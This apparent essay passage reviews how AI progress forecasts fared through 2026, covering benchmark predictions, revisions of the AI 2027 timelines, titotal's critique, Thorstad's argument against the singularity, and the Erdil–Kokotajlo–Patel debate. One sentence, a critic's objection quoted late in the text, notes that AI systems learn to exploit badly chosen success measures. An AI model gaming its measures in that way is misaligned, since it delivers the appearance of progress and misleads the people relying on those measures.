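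The direction of the errors also differs between test scores and other measures. Open Philanthropy found that people making AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the actual share. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

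Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Their predictions are harder to score than panel answers because the leaders seldom specify a threshold. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI for 2026–2029, and 2026 is nearly over.

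### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest miss came from people who know the field well. According to Todd, in December 2024 over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They expected a wait of about 30 years, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, 21 months later, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

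LEAP's experts did only slightly better a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd estimated 7% by the end of 2027.

Some of that caution came from the prize's rules. At least two years must pass between publication and an award, so many experts with low forecasts thought an award by 2027 or 2030 was nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

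A deeper disagreement was about direction. Several experts argued that the current kind of AI could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for such problems, and that solving them would require entirely new AI designs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against this view.

Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". That implied a solution by July 2026. A rival company produced one two months after that, which fits Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders.

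### The moving dates of AI 2027's authors

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, described the scenario its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. They publicly revised those medians to even later dates during 2025, and to earlier dates in 2026.

The table gives the medians from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update by Lifland and colleagues for the "Automated Coder" milestone. They count it as reached once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

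| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo revised his forecast in April mostly because he changed two estimates. He cut the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a constant doubling time, the first change alone would bring a date in late 2029 forward by about a year, and the second would bring it forward another six months. Together they account for roughly the whole revision, without any change in the assumed growth law.

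These revisions are small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Revising dates in both directions is a good sign, because forecasters who always revised the same way could anticipate the next revision and should make it at once. But the April, August and November 2026 revisions all moved to earlier dates, which suggests the group may have been adjusting too slowly.

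The group also estimates how fast events have moved compared with its scenario, *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. A development that the scenario placed two years after its start would take about three years at 65%, and 2.2 to 2.9 years at 70–90%. But revenue was higher than the scenario projected. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

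### The wrong curve or the wrong numbers?

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the older one. He also misread the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, but it looks tiny. Kurzweil complains about this kind of linear thinking, and Todd fell into it even though he knew the trends well.

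But linear thinking doesn't explain the experts' FrontierMath forecast. The best score was 2% in late 2024, and the experts were given a baseline of 19% the following summer. A straight line through those two points reaches 75% before the end of 2027, but the experts didn't expect that score until 2030. They may have expected the remaining problems to be much harder. They may also have thought that progress had stalled, because OpenAI had already reported a score of 24% for its o3 model in December 2024.

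For time horizons, the panel seems to have assumed the right kind of curve but an outdated growth rate. The experts saw a baseline of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, but horizons had been doubling about twice as fast since 2024.

Some forecasts started from the wrong figure. The panel's survey put Americans' use of generative AI at 2% of work hours, and most of the panel expected 4% by the end of 2025. Researchers later revised the starting figure for November 2024 to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% outcome is comparable, the share grew only about 40% from that midpoint, so the panel's forecast was too low even though it overestimated growth. An outdated baseline also explains part of the revenue miss. The 421 forecasters started from $4.7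 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

The mathematics forecasts failed for another reason. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That was a mistake about how much ability an event requires, and someone who predicted benchmark scores perfectly could have made it too.

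Forecasters still disagree strongly about whether time horizons grow superexponentially, so in August Lifland and colleagues looked for alternatives. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then twofold, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20-fold uplift, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) would double in five months. The gain would need just over four doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months. With so few doublings, the date depends little on whether growth is exponential or superexponential.

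### Can 18 months of misses be extrapolated?

Several forecasts were too slow, but their misses are less independent than the table makes them look, which weakens the case for moving every other date forward. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all measure mathematics or coding, so a single speed-up in those fields would produce all three surprises. Recent AI forecasts also cover much less time than the older record, in which Kurzweil and many early AI researchers expected change too soon.

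Forecasters can also correct their mistakes. Todd says he had adopted the faster trend by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. He may have overcorrected on revenue, since his median for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 is $225 billion. LEAP's experts have changed their views less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

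Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two does not show who is right about distant dates. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-range questions did not share a particular view of long-term risks. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

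LEAP's experts give an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Their definition requires an AI system to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The FrontierMath result shows that experts can expect an ability to arrive years later than it does. Many of those occupations have no comparable measure of progress, so nobody can say how large the same error is for them.

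Another of the panel's forecasts can be tested much sooner. In spring 2026 the experts' median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even if task length doubled only every seven months from the 3.1 hours METR reported in May, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

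## When is a sceptical critique of a fast timeline sound?

Most recent AI forecasts turned out too slow, but that does not make every doubt about an early date mistaken. A critic can find a real flaw in a forecast and still tell us little about when the event will happen. Four questions help to show how much a critique has established:

- Does it deny that the change is coming, or only that it will come by a certain date?
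- Does it refute one argument for an early date, or give evidence for a later one?
- Does it name something that will limit progress, and say when?
- Does it allow for the event coming earlier than expected as well as later?

Someone who finds a mistake in a calculation doesn't have to offer a better forecast, but readers are wrong to treat the mistake as evidence for a late date.

### A flawed model and the date it gave

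titotal's 2025 critique of *AI 2027* attacked the model its authors used to date a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The model extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon. It gave a weight of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

titotal objected that 11 data points could not single out that curve. Two upward-bending curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted METR's data almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

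| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* model, one forecaster's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

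titotal endorsed none of them. The two fastest curves put a superhuman coder in mid-2026 by the lower threshold, and none arrived. But METR's long-run trend was too slow. A horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 that doubled every seven months would have reached about an hour by spring 2026, when METR reported 3.1 hours. Doubling every 3.5 months, METR's estimate for 2024–2025, gives three to four hours. The 10% rule on its own gives two to three hours, so these data still cannot distinguish it from steady doubling. METR also changed its set of tasks in between, which makes all these comparisons rough.

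titotal also found that the simulation left out important uncertainty, since every run started from exactly 15 minutes, and every run that used the accelerating curve shortened each doubling by exactly 10%. The forecasters' preferred model appeared to start from an S-curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks. In fact they had entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human score. The fitted curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's entry ran from September 2025 to January 2031. And when titotal ran the simulation backwards, it implied that AI had been slowing research down in 2022.

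*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters' full reply from late 2025, traced the backwards result to a bug. The code interpolated the whole speed-up factor on a logarithmic scale, when it should have interpolated only the part above 1. Halfway between a factor of 1.1 and a superhuman coder's 8.5, it gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections together, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%, which is still high enough to plan for.

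The forecasters also answered titotal's complaint that the date hardly depended on the starting horizon. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the 10% rule ties the doubling time to the AI's ability rather than to the calendar date. Lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds then adds about 36 doublings, all slower than the original first one, and delays the date by about 160 years. This removes the absurd result but provides no evidence for the 10% figure.

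They defended faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons with two arguments. First, an AI that outperformed people on coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which only faster-than-exponential growth could reach with a finite amount of effective compute. Second, they argued that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. Going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should then take less progress than going from one minute to two. titotal had doubted this because AI has far fewer year-long projects than short tasks to learn from.

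The argument from infinite horizons may be right about where the curve ends, but we can't infer from it when the curve bends, just as we can't infer from "every exponential levels off eventually" when growth will slow. Lifland's own rough guess was that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. If he is right, the model's curve bends too early.

titotal offered no alternative date and recommended plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed, but pointed out that people cannot avoid assuming something about dates. Someone who goes to law school and ignores AI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far off. *The practical value of flawed models* also accepts titotal's technical points, but disputes that people should keep flawed models out of their decisions. This seems right if they treat the model as one of several. titotal's table would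 have served a planner in 2025 better than any single row of it.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes a stronger claim than that human-level AI will arrive early. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that growth would then stay fast for long enough to reach that level.

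He gives five reasons. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process, so if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it runs at most ten times as fast. Growth also meets physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms in chips. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

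These reasons work well against the two defences of the hypothesis that Thorstad examines. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in intelligence over an average person allowed him to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

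The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the rate of growth in intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each gain requires. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, growth is hyperbolic with *p* = 2, and in Bostrom's example intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and better software, but research effort on chips had in fact risen 18-fold.

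The same reasons are weaker evidence that growth will be slow. Progress can accelerate even if research gets harder at every step, provided that AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Chips are one of Thorstad's main examples, yet their returns ratio was about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. His case therefore depends much more on his doubt that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power.

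That doubt depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess ratings, but the ratings are logarithmic, so linear gains mean exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. He also asked his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, although it measures task length rather than intelligence.

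The bottleneck argument limits the size of a speed-up more than its date. If bottlenecks limited the speed-up to tenfold, a decade of research could still be done in a year. Thorstad also calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion but which would be very fast for a government planning for the 2040s. He doesn't say when any of his limits would take effect, and he doesn't need to, because he concludes only that nobody has justified much confidence in the hypothesis.

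### What failed predictions show

Another common argument is that people have promised human-level AI for decades and have always been wrong. The economist John Quiggin (2026) makes it in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The essay is largely a review of Kurzweil that Quiggin wrote in 2005, which he thinks already answered most of today's claims.

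Repeated failed forecasts are good evidence that the forecasters' methods were poor. They are much weaker evidence about when the event will happen, because premature predictions fail even for events that eventually happen. Someone who said each year from 1859 that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis within five years would have been right for over 160 years, but would be wrong in the five years before a proof, if one is ever found.

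Even if we accept this induction, it doesn't rule out an early date. Suppose someone knows only that human-level AI failed to arrive in the 76 years after Turing's 1950 forecast, and assumes that its chance of arriving is the same each year but unknown. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that an event will happen in the next *m* years after *n* years without it. That is 10/87, or about 11%, for the next ten years and about 21% for the next 20. These figures ignore everything else learned about AI since 1950, so they are a starting point at best.

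The argument also has to count past forecasts that expected too little change, not only those that expected too much. AI researchers expected a famous open problem in mathematics to be solved in about 2054, and it was solved in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that countries' falling birth rates would soon flatten out, but they kept falling. Mowshowitz goes too far the other way when he writes that past predictive failures "are not what is important", because they are important when today's forecaster uses the same method as the people who failed. A forecast whose predicted date is always 20 years away deserves little trust, but one that follows from a measured doubling time and a stated target needs a separate check.

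### How long should a trend last by default?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and wrote the text of *AI 2027*, argues that sceptics who expect AI progress to level off should either model the process behind the trend, for example by projecting data centre construction and the pace of algorithmic progress, or treat the process as a mystery and default to Lindy's law. Lindy's law predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

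Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that a trend which has lasted *t* years will last at least *s* more is then

(t / (t + s))^α

His answer corresponds to α = 1. With *t* = 7 and *s* = 2, the chance of survival is 7/9, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

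The chance that a trend ends soon depends on the exponent α. With α = 1, the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander states the law as an average, and an average of seven years requires α = 2. That raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40%.

The start date matters even more. Alexander also says that we should count time from the trend's last change. On Epoch AI's evidence, the trend last changed in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

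| Trend, as of December 2026 | Age | Chance of ending within two years, α = 1 | The same, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 60 years | 3% | 6% |
| AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| AI progress since reasoning models | 2.25 years | 47% | 72% |

A sceptic could therefore follow Lindy's law and still expect the current pace to change soon. But the law doesn't predict whether it will speed up or slow down. The pace increased in 2024, and the next change could also be an increase.

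The law also assumes that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its lifetime. But people may start arguing about a trend when its yearly gains are largest, which on an S-curve is the midpoint, where growth begins to slow.

Alexander's two options leave out some reasonable sceptics. One sceptic might look at how long similar trends lasted, without modelling AI or treating it as a complete mystery. Another could accept that the trend will continue but doubt that it leads to the predicted event. For example, a trend in coding tasks might continue for another decade without producing a machine that can manage a hospital.

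A sceptic who expects the trend to stop needs a reason to think it will stop before it reaches the target. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years, from one working week to about two working years. A plateau in 2029 might therefore come too late to prevent the automation of coding.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, while Alexander puts it on sceptics. The burden seems to belong to anyone who is confident either way. Someone who assigns a high probability to an explosion needs evidence that growth will last, and someone who assigns a high probability to an early plateau needs evidence of a nearby ceiling. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data implied such a ceiling, but new models soon passed it.

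### Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower automation. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, better AI does AI research by making much more efficient use of a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data, producing still better AI. This loop continues through many orders of magnitude and might fit ten years of progress into six months.

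Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to make this likely, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Erdil doesn't dispute the direction, and he gives the early date a substantial probability. Even 2040 is a fast timeline by most standards. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that either one warranted serious planning. A 15% chance of such an event would justify many of the same preparations as a 50% chance.

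Erdil made a more general argument for slow automation in a 2025 interview with Patel, saying that there is no trend anyone can literally extrapolate to full automation. This is a good argument against people who extrapolate benchmark scores and treat the endpoint as full automation. But it applies equally to a forecast of full automation by 2040, which must then also rest on judgement.

He has sometimes been too cautious. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he says he had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics. But his dates may have moved less than they seem to have. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median as about 2055–2060, but that was for when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year, which could come well after full automation.

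Patel spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn as people do would limit its usefulness. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He changed his mind about what that implies because AI might become good at AI research first and then use that ability to remove its other weaknesses.

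He gives three main reasons. First, AI research, like mathematics, has many measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Second, better learning methods tend to work in many areas. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation but proved useful for generating images and much else. Third, a study he helped to fund found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, than better model designs did. In the public datasets studied, most of the improvement came from filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

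One critic he quotes, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing a measure is most of the work, because AI systems learn to exploit bad ones. Patel's examples show that some good measures exist, but not that testing against them takes little computing power. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research even if a computer can check every result. In Epoch AI's test, the two models that had not already learned the human training method fell far short of it, despite thousands of dollars for experiments.

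His prediction also goes well beyond the evidence of a speed-up so far. He imagines one year bringing as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would be about a sixfold speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, so the remaining factor of three has to come from models that don't exist yet.

Narayanan, who is sceptical of explosive growth, comes closer than Erdil to naming a specific limit, which is the hard-to-specify work between tasks. In a September 2026 note, he adds that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI may worsen the slowdown by making researchers' ideas more alike. He therefore expects no sudden change as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, a prediction that could soon be tested against companies' own figures.

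### The same questions for fast forecasts

Proponents of fast timelines have to show that growth is fast now and explain why it will last. METR's estimate for Anthropic, like Chalmers's example of Turing, is an observation of one point on a curve. It makes an early date more likely but cannot show that the loop will keep accelerating through many more rounds. Kokotajlo's claim that AI's remaining weaknesses will quickly disappear needs its own evidence, as does a sceptic's claim that they will persist.

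The *AI 2027* team is more open about its errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at this rate the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that dating automated coding by time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon is long enough to indicate automated coding, or whether any finite one is. These objections are close to titotal's, and the forecasters responded by adding other methods.

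Their move to 2027 in November is harder to assess, because it relied heavily on one report with much of its evidence redacted. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He points out that small differences in acceleration can move a date a lot, and that a plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later.

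| Critique | What it attacks | How far it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| titotal on *AI 2027* | One model's early date | Finds real errors and too little uncertainty; offers no evidence for a particular later date |
| Thorstad | Long-lasting accelerating growth after human-level AI | Shows that two leading defences are weak; leaves fast growth over a few decades possible |
| "Forecasters have always been wrong", as in Quiggin's subtitle | Forecasters' reliability | Justifies wide ranges; says little about forecasts made by other methods |
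| "Every exponential levels off" | Endless growth | True, but gives no date without a known ceiling |
| Ge and colleagues' S-curve | METR's exponential trend | Showed that other curves fit; new models passed its implied ceiling |
| Erdil | A software-only explosion within three years | A fair reading of limited evidence; his own date of 2040 rests on judgement |
| Narayanan on automated research | The step from automated tasks to faster progress | Names a limit that people can test; METR's estimate counts against it, but not decisively |
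| *AI as Normal Technology* | Rapid economic transformation | Strong on adoption by firms; does little to delay dates for AI capabilities |
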